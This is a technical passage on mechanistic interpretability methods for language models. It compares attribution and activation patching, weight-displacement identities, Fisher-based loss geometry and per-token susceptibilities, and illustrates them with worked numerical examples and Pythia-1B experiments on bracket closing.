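A full sweep needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Write M for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and δ for the difference between the replacement and the original. The exact effect and its estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) and Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the metric changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, gives the gradient for every component. Besides the gradient, the researcher needs only the activations from the two ordinary runs.

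The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate until the activation is fully replaced. In the invented example, let M be the log probability of "Art", which is minus the loss. Denoising 1:6 raises M by 3.74, but the estimate from the gradient in the corrupted run is a rise of 5.55. Noising 1:6 lowers M by 2.26, but the estimate from the gradient in the clean run is a fall of only 0.45. The clean run already gives "Art" a probability of 0.87, so small changes to its logit have little effect on M, but a large decrease has a large effect. The gradient would give the exact change in the logit difference here, since that metric is linear in the heads' contributions.

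The largest omitted term is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Adding it changes the two estimates to a rise of 4.84 and a fall of 1.16, which are better but still well off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies this error in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, using the log probability of the correct token as the metric. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects.

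Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections had used the curvature at the patched component, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that produces the error. Adding the second-order term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases, but on factual recall the error stayed above 35 per cent for every model. In the other case, the replacement was so large that the correction overshot, and the error rose from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the replacement into five steps reduced it to 18 per cent.

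These errors can change which heads a researcher notices. In sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a known head in GPT-2 small detects the repeated name. It ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The estimate is therefore best used to shortlist components for exact patching. Zhang and Wang describe it as a way to screen components, as does the 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models*.

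### What the result is relative to

Patching shows which components account for the difference between two prompts, so it can miss a necessary component, depending on the pair chosen. When the corrupted prompt has "Prior Use", the previous-token heads write almost the same thing in both runs at the position that matters, namely that the preceding token was "Prior". Patching these heads therefore changes almost nothing, although the circuit cannot work without them. If the corrupted prompt has "Public Art" instead, they account for the whole difference, and patching them has a large effect.

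The 2026 fairness paper interprets a null result as showing that a component is not on a causal path between the corrupted input and the output difference. That wording fits the "Prior Use" case because it concerns the output difference and leaves open whether the head is needed, but it is too strong as a general rule. Zhao points out that a patch can also fail because of redundant circuits or because the clean value does not fit the corrupted context.

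The result also depends on the metric. By logit difference, 1:6 accounts for 0.75 of the gap between the prompts under both denoising and noising. By the loss on "Art", denoising recovers 0.93 of the gap, but noising reproduces only 0.57 of it. The loss flattens out once "Art" is the most likely token, so the last part of any improvement barely changes it. Ablation deltas have the same property because they are differences in loss, so a head can look unimportant if it supports a prediction whose probability is already close to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but a patch that merely damages the network can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. They advise computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the network.

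The experimenter must also choose the replacement value, as in the three ablations of 1:6, and this choice can change the measured results markedly. Lastly, each result comes from one set of trained weights. A result about 1:6 may not hold for the head with the same label in another copy of the network, because the copies have their induction heads in different positions.

People who favour interventions value their precision. Anyone with the weights can check in one run whether replacing the output of 1:6 at this token with this vector raises the loss on 'Art' by 2.26. The check involves no sampling and no choice of nβ or γ, both of which affect a susceptibility. The result also concerns the network as it is, on an input it actually received, and needs no assumption about how training would have gone with other data.

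A researcher can make broader claims by stating what the average covers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over a stated population of prompt pairs and interventions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result gives no information about behaviour outside the prompts tested. This defends the individual measurement well, but it helps less with finding out what the head does in general, which is usually the purpose of the experiment, because the researcher chose the population, perhaps with a hypothesis in mind.

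### What researchers now conclude from it

Recent writers disagree about how much a successful patch shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that patching allows "definitive causal claims", and that a component scoring near 1 is a sufficient mediator of the information under study. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models reading computer code, takes a more modest view, following Heimersheim and Nanda: a result shows a causal contribution under a specified setup but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

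Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a patch supports a claim about an edit's average effect on a metric over a set of prompts, but does not show that the component is *the* mechanism, since other components might produce the same change. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. This pilot study inferred the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false conclusions.

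Joshi and colleagues also hold that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and that establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed. This requirement seems too strict for a deterministic network. Rerunning the network on the same sentence keeps the text, the weights and everything before the patched component fixed, so the experiment computes what would have happened with the chosen replacement. Their objection does apply to the phrase "without the head", which has no definite meaning until someone picks a replacement value.

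A harder problem is that a patch can produce the expected output through a mechanism the network does not normally use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual conclusions: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric reflects the property of interest. Papers rarely state these assumptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a 2024 demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are disconnected or dormant in normal operation. In such a case the patch does cause the change, but it reveals little about how the unmodified network produces its answer.

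According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching identifies where information becomes causally effective while the network runs, such as where several signals combine. The weights that supply the information, which many people want to find, may lie elsewhere. The paper therefore transplants weights from one model into another and uses activation patching only to identify the components that route or combine the signal.

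## The view that both measure one map from weights to predictions

Changing a head's weights and changing its activations both affect the prediction by changing the vector that the rest of the network receives from the head. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) build a theory on this fact in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They argue that intervening on activations and studying the loss around the trained weights both describe the same map from a component's weights to the model's predictions, and differ only in what they extract from it.

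Ji and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with about a billion weights and found partial agreement. But they did not measure susceptibilities, so their results are only indirect evidence about the disagreement that Baker and colleagues found.

### A displaced weight is a patched activation

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the weights of the previous-token head 0:1 and runs the patent sentence through the small transformer. The head reads the same input as before, because nothing earlier in the network has changed, but its output changes by Δo. The second layer then applies its unchanged weights to a slightly different residual stream.

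Now the researcher restores the old weights, runs the sentence again and adds Δo to the output of 0:1 at every position. The second layer receives exactly what it received in the altered network and applies the same functions to it, so its results are the same too. In a deeper network, the argument repeats layer by layer up to the logits. If u is the displacement of the head's weights, then

p(y | x; w\* + u) = p(y | x; w\*, with Δo(u) added to the head's output).

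This identity is exact for displacements of any size, provided that the weights affect the rest of the network only through the component's output and the patch covers that output at every position. If several heads change together, their outputs must come from a run in which all of them are displaced, because displacing an early head changes the input to later ones.

Ji and colleagues checked the identity on one MLP and one head, using eight displaced settings of each component on each of two sets of inputs. Patching reproduced every log probability exactly for the MLP and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference they attribute to rounding. They also used the identity to test what kind of information a weight displacement disturbs. They patched in only part of Δo for the head, which helps choose a closing bracket, keeping the part along three directions that distinguish the possible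 closing brackets. On artificial bracket strings, those three directions accounted for 0.67 of the full effect, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for random sets of 94 directions. On ordinary text, the three directions accounted for only 0.05.

The head-only part of a susceptibility score therefore already consists of patching effects. Each altered copy of the network that SGLD produces for a head makes the same predictions as the original network with some vector added to that head's output. The effect of that patch on a token is the token's loss in the altered copy minus its loss in the trained network. The score still differs from an ablation delta because SGLD rather than the researcher determines the patches, and because the score is a covariance over many patches rather than the size of one effect.

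### Patches that no small displacement can produce

The identity converts a change in weights into a change in activations. The reverse is easy for one text and one position, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a construction for an MLP. Suppose the MLP's output is W·a, where W is the output weight matrix and a is the vector it multiplies, and the patch adds a vector d to that output. For any vector b with b·a = 1, adding the matrix d·bᵀ to W has the same effect, because the new output is W·a + d·(b·a) = W·a + d.

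Matching a patch on two texts can take a much larger weight edit than matching it on one, and is sometimes impossible. If a is (3, 4) on the first text, the smallest suitable b is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. On a second text where a is (4, 3), the same edit adds 0.96·d, almost the whole patch. But if the patch adds d on the first text and subtracts it on the second, the only b that does both is (−1, 1), with length 1.41, so the displacement has to be about seven times as large. If the two texts give the same a, no edit to W can add d on one and subtract it on the other.

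A patching experiment usually covers many prompts, with a different replacement for each. A single change to the weights would have to produce all of these replacements. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) shows how to remove a context from a model's input and write the context's effect into the weights without changing the output. The method has the same limit, because the researchers recalculate the update for every token. Infinitely many updates would also work for each token.

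Adding the same vector on every text is a simpler case. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the effect of a weight change on an activation as ΔW·h + Δb, where h is the layer's input and b is its bias, a vector of weights added regardless of the input. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, amounts to changing b alone. A patch taken from another prompt rarely adds the same vector on every text.

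The location of a patch also matters, because patching a whole residual stream can change more than changing any one component that writes to it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small weight changes and small activation changes have closely related first-order effects on an MLP, but that the equivalence fails when the intervention is on the residual stream. An MLP reads the stream x and adds its output F(x), so the stream becomes x + F(x). Reweighting the MLP's output can change only F(x), while scaling the stream changes both terms. In the paper's example, F(x) is zero for negative x. At x = −1, any reweighting of F leaves the stream at −1, while scaling the stream by 1.1 moves it to −1.1.

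Ji and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that an arbitrary patch, a zero ablation or a mean replacement need not correspond to a small weight change in one direction that works for all inputs. Zero ablation does correspond to a large weight change, which they make by setting the component's output weights to zero. This moves the matrix by 100 per cent of its typical size, twice the largest change they count as local.

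### The Fisher trace and the gain Fisher

To compare the two kinds of measurement, Ji and colleagues need a common scale for changes in prediction. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log probability that each possible next token loses, weighted by the trained model's own probabilities. It is zero when the predictions are unchanged and positive otherwise. For a displacement u of one component's weights, with all the others fixed, the loss they study is

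K(u) = average over contexts x of KL( p(· | x; w\*) ‖ p(· | x; w\* + u) ) ≈ ½ uᵀFu.

F is the component's Fisher information. K measures distance from the trained model's own predictions, so the trained weights minimize it exactly. The theory requires an exact minimum, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The unit of u is the typical size of a weight in each matrix, so 0.1 means a change of about a tenth of that size.

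The Fisher trace is ½ tr F, half the sum of F's diagonal entries. Randomly changing all the component's weights by a typical size r raises K on average by r² times the Fisher trace, plus smaller terms. At the end of training, the Fisher trace of one first-layer head was 0.054, so random changes of typical size 0.1 to its weights raise K by about 0.0005 on average. The Fisher trace of the fourth-layer MLP was 0.520, but that MLP has about 16 times as many weights, all of which contribute to the trace.

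Multiplying the component's output by 1 + g raises K by about ½g² times the gain Fisher. Setting g to −0.05 weakens the component slightly, and setting it to −1 is zero ablation. Multiplying the output is the same as multiplying the output weights, so the gain Fisher measures the effect of changing the weights along one direction in the space that the Fisher trace sums over.

Both quantities depend on how strongly a change in the component's output affects the later network. In the invented patent example, head 1:6 adds 3 to the logit of "Art", a token with probability 0.87. A small change δ in that logit raises K by ½·p(1 − p)·δ², and p(1 − p) is 0.12. The gain Fisher is therefore 3² × 0.12, or 1.04. For the Fisher trace, suppose the 3 comes from two weights of 1.5, each multiplying an input of 1. Changing either weight by one unit moves the logit by 1 unit, so the trace is ½ × 0.12 × (1.5²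 + 1.5²), or 0.26.

If another part of the network lowers the probability of "Art" to 0.5, p(1 − p) rises to 0.25 and both quantities more than double, even though the head has not changed. Ji and colleagues expect loss geometry and ablation effects to move together because of this shared factor, p(1 − p).

The two measures can still disagree. If the second weight were −1.5, the contributions would cancel and the head would write nothing, so the gain Fisher and the effect of ablating the head would both be zero. With the same probability for "Art", the Fisher trace would still be 0.26, because changing either weight alone would change the prediction.

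The gain Fisher is also only a local estimate of the effect of ablation. In the first version of the example, the quadratic formula at g = −1 gives K = 0.52, but the exact value is 0.87.

The learning coefficient discards even more. When a fixed number of independent weight directions affect the predictions, the coefficient is half that number, however strong the effects are. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight and a scale factor s. Its coefficient is ½ for every s, while the effect of setting the weight to zero is s²/2 and can be as small or as large as one likes. The practical estimate lies between the extremes. For a quadratic loss it is

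½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where the μ are the curvatures in the different directions, r is how far the weights may wander, and τ has the role that nβ had earlier. A direction with τr²μ = 0.01 contributes 0.005, in proportion to its curvature. One with τr²μ = 100 contributes 0.495, nearly the maximum. A small τ therefore gives a multiple of the Fisher trace, and a large τ gives something close to a count of the constrained directions.

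### A test on nested brackets

Ji and colleagues ran their test on Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. They used all 154 released checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000.

The task was to close nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )". A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list of the open brackets from which the most recent comes off first. Researchers therefore know the correct value of every intermediate quantity and can look for it in the network. The main inputs were 128 strings with four types of bracket, which gave 5,475 positions where the next token was a closing bracket. Pythia-1B ranked the correct token first at 59.5 per cent of these positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

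The researchers identified the circuit using only interventions, without using the geometry to choose components. They zero-ablated every component, then restored components one at a time until the model had recovered 80 per cent of the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. They used attention patterns, probes and path patching to determine each component's role. The 26 components encode the brackets, update the stack, read off the required type, map it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. As a check on new strings, they removed the directions that represent the stack from the eight components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing equally many random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

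They then measured the Fisher trace, the gain Fisher and the learning-coefficient estimate for every component at every checkpoint. They kept only displacements that left the predictions nearly unchanged, because standard SGLD chains had moved weights by several times their typical size. For comparison, they measured the effect of zero ablation by the KL divergence it caused at the same positions. KL divergence doesn't depend on whether a component helps or hinders the task, so a harmful head can score as highly as a useful one.

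### How well the geometry tracked ablation

At the final checkpoint, the learning-coefficient estimate and the ablation effect ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the overall figure isn't just a result of MLPs being larger than heads. At the setting used, the learning-coefficient estimate is essentially the Fisher trace, and the two ranked the components almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

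To compare development during training, they followed each component across the checkpoints, removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlated what remained. The table gives the median over the 144 components. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the typical ablation history of the whole model instead of its own, so a high value suggests a shared trend.

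| Geometric quantity | Own ablation effect, level | Own ablation effect, change between checkpoints | Typical ablation effect, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Learning-coefficient estimate at large τ | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The main positive result is the association of 0.51 between a component's ablation history and changes in its Fisher trace. The association was positive for 97 per cent of the components, and was 0.55 in a subset of 33 measured on fresh strings. But the typical ablation history predicted these changes about as well as the component's own, at 0.50, and the history of a randomly chosen other component still gave 0.26. For 82 per cent of the components, their own history did better than the median result from other components' histories, so there is some component-specific signal on top of a large common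 one.

In a further experiment, Ji and colleagues traced where the common part comes from. They built hybrid networks by mixing weights from two checkpoints, which let them divide each change in a Fisher trace among its sources. The weights that shape the component's input accounted for 35% of the change, the component's own weights for 21%, and the remaining weights, including the later layers, for 44%. Late in training, the traces rose because the components' inputs had changed, even though the components' own weights would have lowered them. So although the Fisher trace varies only one component's weights, its changes over training come largely from the rest of the network.

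The gain Fisher is specific to its component and follows ablation almost perfectly. Once it is taken into account, the Fisher trace has almost no association with ablation (0.02 for levels and 0.07 for changes). The close match between the gain Fisher and ablation is unsurprising, because the gain Fisher measures the effect of turning a component's output down slightly, and zero ablation turns it down completely. It mostly shows that small and full versions of the same intervention rank components similarly. That is useful for avoiding the choice of a replacement value, but it is weak evidence that a measurement over all weight directions captures the results of interventions.

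The estimate at large τ would be better evidence, since it is specific to each component and isn't a weakened ablation. Its correlation with ablation changes was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component's effect grows along directions the data already constrain, and a count does not register growth along a direction it has already counted. The estimate therefore works worse for the components that someone studying the circuit would most want to follow.

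### Groups of heads and ordinary text

Ji and colleagues describe a minimal OR gate, f = a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The loss is also completely flat when only a varies, so neither single ablations nor the loss geometry of one component at a time reveals the role that a and b share.

The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B behaved partly like this. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong closing brackets by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to 0.08. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so the joint effect had become mostly the sum of the separate effects, although the model performed similarly at the two checkpoints.

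Changes in the summed Fisher traces of these heads had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in their summed single ablations and 0.03 with changes in their joint ablation. This fits the prediction that measuring components one at a time captures only their individual effects. However, the 0.71 is for ablation measured by KL, and the 0.03 is for the drop in the logit difference. The contrast is much less clear when both use the logit difference. The correlation for the summed single ablations is then 0.22, with an uncertainty interval from 0.06 to 0.40, which overlaps the interval for the joint ablation, −0.15 to 0.20.

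The theory also predicts that displacing two components together should reveal how they interact. The researchers compared a measure of the pair's joint curvature with the part of the joint ablation's effect that the components' individual effects and a simplified linear model could not explain. For 43 pairs in the circuit, the median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The difference is consistent, but most of the variation in how pairs interact remains unexplained.

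At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the learning-coefficient estimate and zero ablation was 0.64 on artificial strings but 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets, where it was −0.18 for the heads alone. The ordinary-text sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for ordinary text. The result also depends on the units. When they gave every weight a displacement of the same absolute size, instead of one proportional to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on ordinary text. Agreement was weaker on ordinary text in both versions, but the change of units raised the correlation there by 0.40, and the theory does not determine which units are right.

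The researchers repeated the comparison with the output moved only 1 per cent of the way towards zero. The correlation on ordinary text was 0.19, about the same as for full ablation, so the drop does not come from ablation being too drastic. The quadratic approximation is accurate at that scale, so the two measures disagree because they cover different directions. Ablation moves a component's output along one line, whereas the Fisher trace averages over all the directions in which the component's weights could move, including those along which the trained component's contributions cancel.

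### A level and its rate of change

Even if the correlations had all been close to 1, they would not have shown that susceptibility and ablation agree. The Fisher trace and the learning-coefficient estimate are levels that describe how tightly the data constrain a component. A susceptibility describes how the expected component loss responds when the data change, and Baker and colleagues call it a kind of "rate of change" of the learning coefficient. A level does not determine its rate of change, so two heads with the same learning coefficient can respond quite differently to more computer code in the data.

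The correlations between changes do not fill this gap, because they concern changes from one checkpoint to the next. Those changes come from training, which moves all the weights at once on a fixed collection of text, whereas a tilt changes the text and keeps the trained weights as its reference point.

A small example illustrates the difference. Suppose a head has one weight v, measured from its trained value, and the excess population loss is ½·10·v². With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, as in the small transformer, the posterior variance of v is 1/(30·10 + 300) = 1/600, and the learning-coefficient estimate is 30 · ½ · 10/600 = 0.25. Tilting the data by 1 per cent toward a token whose loss has curvature 20 and zero slope at the trained weight raises the combined curvature to 10.1 and lowers the variance to 1/603.

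- The estimate for the tilted data is 30 · ½ · 10.1/603 = 0.2512, so the level has risen.
- The component loss in a susceptibility keeps the original curvature of 10. Its scaled average is 30 · ½ · 10/603 = 0.2488, so the susceptibility is negative.

For a token whose loss is flat, both signs reverse. Two heads with a level of 0.25 can therefore have opposite susceptibilities to the same token, if one head's weight strongly affects the loss on that token and the other's does not. In this example, the susceptibility also has the opposite sign to the change in the level. "Rate of change of the learning coefficient" therefore describes susceptibility only loosely at the settings researchers use, because the pull towards the trained weights is as strong as the pull from the data.

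A separate difficulty is that K, the loss Ji and colleagues chose, compares two full distributions over next tokens and does not depend on which token actually came next. Tilting the data toward "Art" after the second "Prior" would change K exactly as tilting it toward "to" there would, since both only give that context more weight. Per-token susceptibilities can differ between the two tokens, and may have opposite signs, so the distinction between expression and suppression has no counterpart in K.

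Some of their measurements could nevertheless support a more direct test. K is an average over positions in the text, so if a share h of the positions comes from ordinary text and the rest from artificial strings, a component's Fisher trace is exactly (1 − h) times its value on the strings plus h times its value on ordinary text. Its rate of change with h is therefore the difference between the two values. The same holds for the KL after zero ablation. One could compute both differences for all 144 components and see whether they agree. The fall in the correlation from 0.64 to 0.16 gives some reason to doubt that they would, since quantities that change in step with the data should stay aligned, though 177 positions is a small sample. As the one-weight model shows, the test would still compare rates of change of a level, not susceptibilities.

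A closer approach is to measure susceptibilities at several points along a change in the data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines the susceptibility at any value of h, not only at the training distribution. Adding up these values from h = 0 to h = 1 and multiplying by nβ would give the total change in the expected loss between the two data sets. The expected loss at the start would need a separate measurement.

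## Why a component can matter in one sense and not the other

Much of the disagreement between the two measures arises because they depend on different parts of the loss. Near the trained weights, the loss on any token is approximately a linear term plus a quadratic term in the weights. Ablation depends on both terms. If the network is exactly at a minimum of the population loss, the susceptibility depends only on how much the token's quadratic term differs from the average token's.

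### The calculation with one weight

Suppose a head has a single weight, which scales its output, and let v be the displacement of that weight from its trained value. For small v, the loss on a token changes by

g·v + ½·h·v²,

where g is the slope and h is the curvature. (The letter h stood for the size of a tilt earlier. Here ε does.) Both numbers differ from token to token. At a minimum of the population loss, the slopes average to zero over the training data, but individual tokens can still have steep ones. Training stops where the tokens that would gain from a larger weight balance those that would gain from a smaller one. The population loss then changes by ½·H·v², where H is the average curvature.

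Ablation moves the weight by a fixed distance d. If the trained weight is 1, zero ablation means d = −1. The ablation delta is

g·d + ½·h·d².

For the susceptibility, the weight varies over the localized posterior, which here is a bell curve centred on v = 0 with variance s² = 1/(nβ·H + γ). The component loss is ½·H·v². The token's loss relative to the population loss is g·v + ½·(h − H)·v², plus a constant that has no effect on a covariance. The covariance of the two therefore has two parts:

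- The slope part is ½·H·g times the covariance of v² and v. This is zero, because the bell curve is symmetric.
- The curvature part is ¼·H·(h − H) times the variance of v². For a bell curve, that variance is 2s⁴.

Putting back the minus sign gives

χ = −½·H·(h − H)·s⁴.

The slope drops out because its effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose H = 1 and the weight moves by 0.3 in either direction. The population loss rises by 0.045 both times. On a token with slope −2 and curvature 1, the loss falls by 0.555 in one direction and rises by 0.645 in the other. The average is a rise of 0.045, the same as for the population. Apart from this small rise, displacements that raise the population loss are as likely to lower this token's loss as to raise it.

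In this model, the susceptibility measures how close the weight must stay to its trained value for a token to be predicted well, compared with the average token. This differs from how much the head improves the prediction of that token.

### Three kinds of token

This constructed example has H = 1, nβ = 9 and γ = 1, so s² = 0.1. Ablation moves the weight by d = −1, and the data contain three types of token.

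| Type | Share of data | Slope g | Curvature h | Ablation delta | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.005 |
| C | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.0025 |
| Average | | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

As expected, the slopes average to zero, the curvatures to H, the ablation deltas to ½·H·d² = 0.5, and the susceptibilities to zero.

Type A depends heavily on the head, since removing it raises the loss by 2.5, but type A's susceptibility is exactly zero because its curvature is average. Removing the head makes no difference to type B, but type B's negative susceptibility would normally count as expression, meaning that the head helps to predict the token. Type B would be predicted best with the weight at half its trained value, where its loss is 0.25 lower. The two measures agree only on type C, where removing the head improves prediction and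 the positive susceptibility counts as suppression.

Over all the tokens, weighted by share, the correlation between the two columns is −0.09. The columns have opposite sign conventions, so the correlation would be close to −1 if both measured the same thing. A very small correlation like the one Baker and colleagues found can therefore occur without an error in either measurement. It could arise simply because slopes vary more between tokens than curvatures do, although the example doesn't establish that this happens in the small transformer.

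The susceptibility predicts the effect of a tilt, so we can check it by carrying out the tilt. Suppose we replace 1 per cent of the data with type B. The tilted loss has curvature 1.01 and a slope of 0.01 at the trained weight. The posterior variance becomes 1/(9 × 1.01 + 1) = 0.0991, and the centre moves to −9 × 0.01/10.09 = −0.0089. The component loss still uses the original curvature, so its expected value falls from 0.05 to ½ × (0.0991 + 0.0089²) = 0.04959. The susceptibility predicts 0.05 − 9 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.04955.

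The small difference comes from the slope of type B, which moves the centre of the cloud away from the minimum. The loss added by this shift grows with the square of the tilt, so it doesn't affect the rate of change at ε = 0 but does affect the response to a tilt of finite size. Tilting the data 1 per cent toward type A raises the expected component loss to 0.05016, although the predicted change is zero. A 10 per cent tilt raises it to 0.066. Tilting 10 per cent toward type B lowers the expected loss only to 0.0493, while the linear prediction is 0.0455. The slopes that dominate ablation therefore also matter to the response once the change in the data is large enough.

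### Many weights

A real head has thousands of weights, so v becomes a list of displacements and the curvatures become matrices. Write H_i for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on token i, H for the average of these matrices, and S for the posterior covariance, which is the inverse of nβ·H + γ·I. The same calculation gives

χ = −½ · tr( H S (H_i − H) S ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ablation delta is gᵀd + ½·dᵀH_i d, with d now the list of displacements that removes the head.

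The formula is easier to read along the directions in which H is diagonal. If the population loss has curvature μ along one of them and the token has curvature h there, the direction contributes

−½ · μ·(h − μ) / (nβ·μ + γ)².

The factor μ/(nβ·μ + γ)² determines how much a difference in curvature counts toward the susceptibility. It is largest at μ = γ/nβ, which is 10 at the settings of Baker and colleagues. Directions with curvature 0.1 or 1,000 get about a twenty-fifth of that weight, because the component loss hardly changes in flat directions and the cloud spreads very little in steep ones. Ablation doesn't weight directions this way, since it moves the weights along a single line by whatever distance removes the head. Even if all the slopes were zero, the two measures could disagree because they combine different curvatures. For example, a token with a curvature above average in one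 direction and equally far below it in another can have a susceptibility of zero and a sizeable ablation delta.

Elliott and Murfet derive the curvature term differently in their primer. They expand averages over the posterior in powers of 1/nβ, leaving out the pull toward the trained weights for simplicity. When two quantities both have nonzero slopes at the minimum, the leading part of their covariance is the product of the slopes, weighted by the inverse of H and divided by nβ. This is the classical influence function, which is used in statistics to estimate how a fitted model responds to extra weight on one observation. The component loss has zero slope at the minimum, so this term vanishes, and the first remaining terms are smaller by a factor of nβ. One of them is the trace above with γ set to zero, −tr(H_i H⁻¹ − I)/(2(nβ)²).

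The primer concludes that the flattest directions dominate, since the inverse of H is largest there. With γ at 300, this no longer holds for directions with curvature below 10, because the pull toward the trained weights keeps the sampled weights from spreading along them.

The discussion above covers only the part of the score that comes from varying the head's weights alone. The estimator also contains the shared term described earlier, which can be just as large. In the example, the shared term would raise type A's score from 0 to 0.005 if type A's relative loss averaged 0.1 higher when the whole network varies than when only the head does.

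### Three ways the slope comes back

The slope drops out only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the trained weights are at a minimum, the population loss is a symmetric bowl near them, and the quantity that responds to the tilt is the population loss.

Training ends at a point that is only roughly a minimum. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge this and point out that it affects all applications of singular learning theory to neural networks. If the population loss still has a slope G at the trained weight, the pull toward that weight keeps the cloud from settling at the true minimum, and the susceptibility gains a term of approximately

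−γ · G · (g − G) · s⁴.

Adding 0.1 to every slope in the example, so that G = 0.1, changes type A's susceptibility from 0 to +0.002, type B's from −0.005 to −0.0059, and type C's from +0.0025 to +0.0020. These changes are modest, but the term grows with γ. At γ = 300 and for a weight with average curvature 10, a remaining slope of 0.05 combined with a token slope 1 above average contributes as much as a token curvature 3 above average. How much this matters in the small transformer depends on how far training had converged for each head.

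Even at an exact minimum, the bowl may be lopsided. If the population loss contains a cubic term, (α/6)·v³, a token's slope shifts the cloud toward the steeper or the shallower side. Elliott and Murfet give this term for γ = 0. With the pull included, the one-weight version is

α · g · s⁴ · (nβ·H·s² − ½).

With α = 0.5, which changes the population loss one standard deviation from the minimum by only about 5 per cent, the susceptibilities of the three types become roughly −0.004, −0.003 and +0.0035, so type A now has the most negative score. A shift toward the steeper side makes the loss rise faster but also narrows the cloud, and these effects oppose each other. The narrowing has the larger effect if the data constrain the weight more tightly than γ does. The effects cancel if the two constrain it equally, and the sign of the term reverses if γ is stronger. At the original settings for the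 small transformer, the reversal applies to every direction with curvature below 10, so even the sign of the slope's contribution depends on the sampler's settings.

Finally, a researcher can replace the population loss with something else. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use the covariance between the losses on two individual inputs. In the one-weight model, this is

g_i·g_j·s² + ½·h_i·h_j·s⁴.

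Here the slopes contribute the larger part. Type A has a covariance of 0.405 with itself, −0.19 with type B and −0.0975 with type C. These average to 0.005 over the data, which is the ordinary covariance between the population loss and a token of average curvature. The draws therefore contain the information about the slope, but the component loss is an average over the data, and averaging removes that information. The variance of a token's own loss when one head varies would rank type A first, as ablation does, but it would not distinguish a head that helps from one that hurts.

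This also affects how to interpret a zero. Adam and colleagues show that two tasks have zero covariance if the network solves them with separate sets of weights. They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate input vocabulary for each operation. Over 10,000 inputs, covariances between the tasks clustered around zero and those within each task were much larger, although they could not confirm that the network used separate mechanisms. A susceptibility of zero doesn't similarly indicate that a token doesn't use the head. In the example, type A needs the head most and has zero susceptibility, while a token that doesn't use the head at all has g = h = 0 and a susceptibility of +0.005.

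### A head that serves every token equally

Suppose every token has curvature 1 and the same slope. The slopes average to zero, so each must be zero. Removing the head then raises the loss on every token by 0.5, so ablation detects the head. The per-token susceptibilities are all zero because no token differs from the average, so they cannot detect it.

The learning coefficient would show it too. In the example, the estimate is 9 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.45, close to the maximum of ½ for a single weight. Tilting the data toward one token or another doesn't change this value, because all tokens constrain the weight in the same way.

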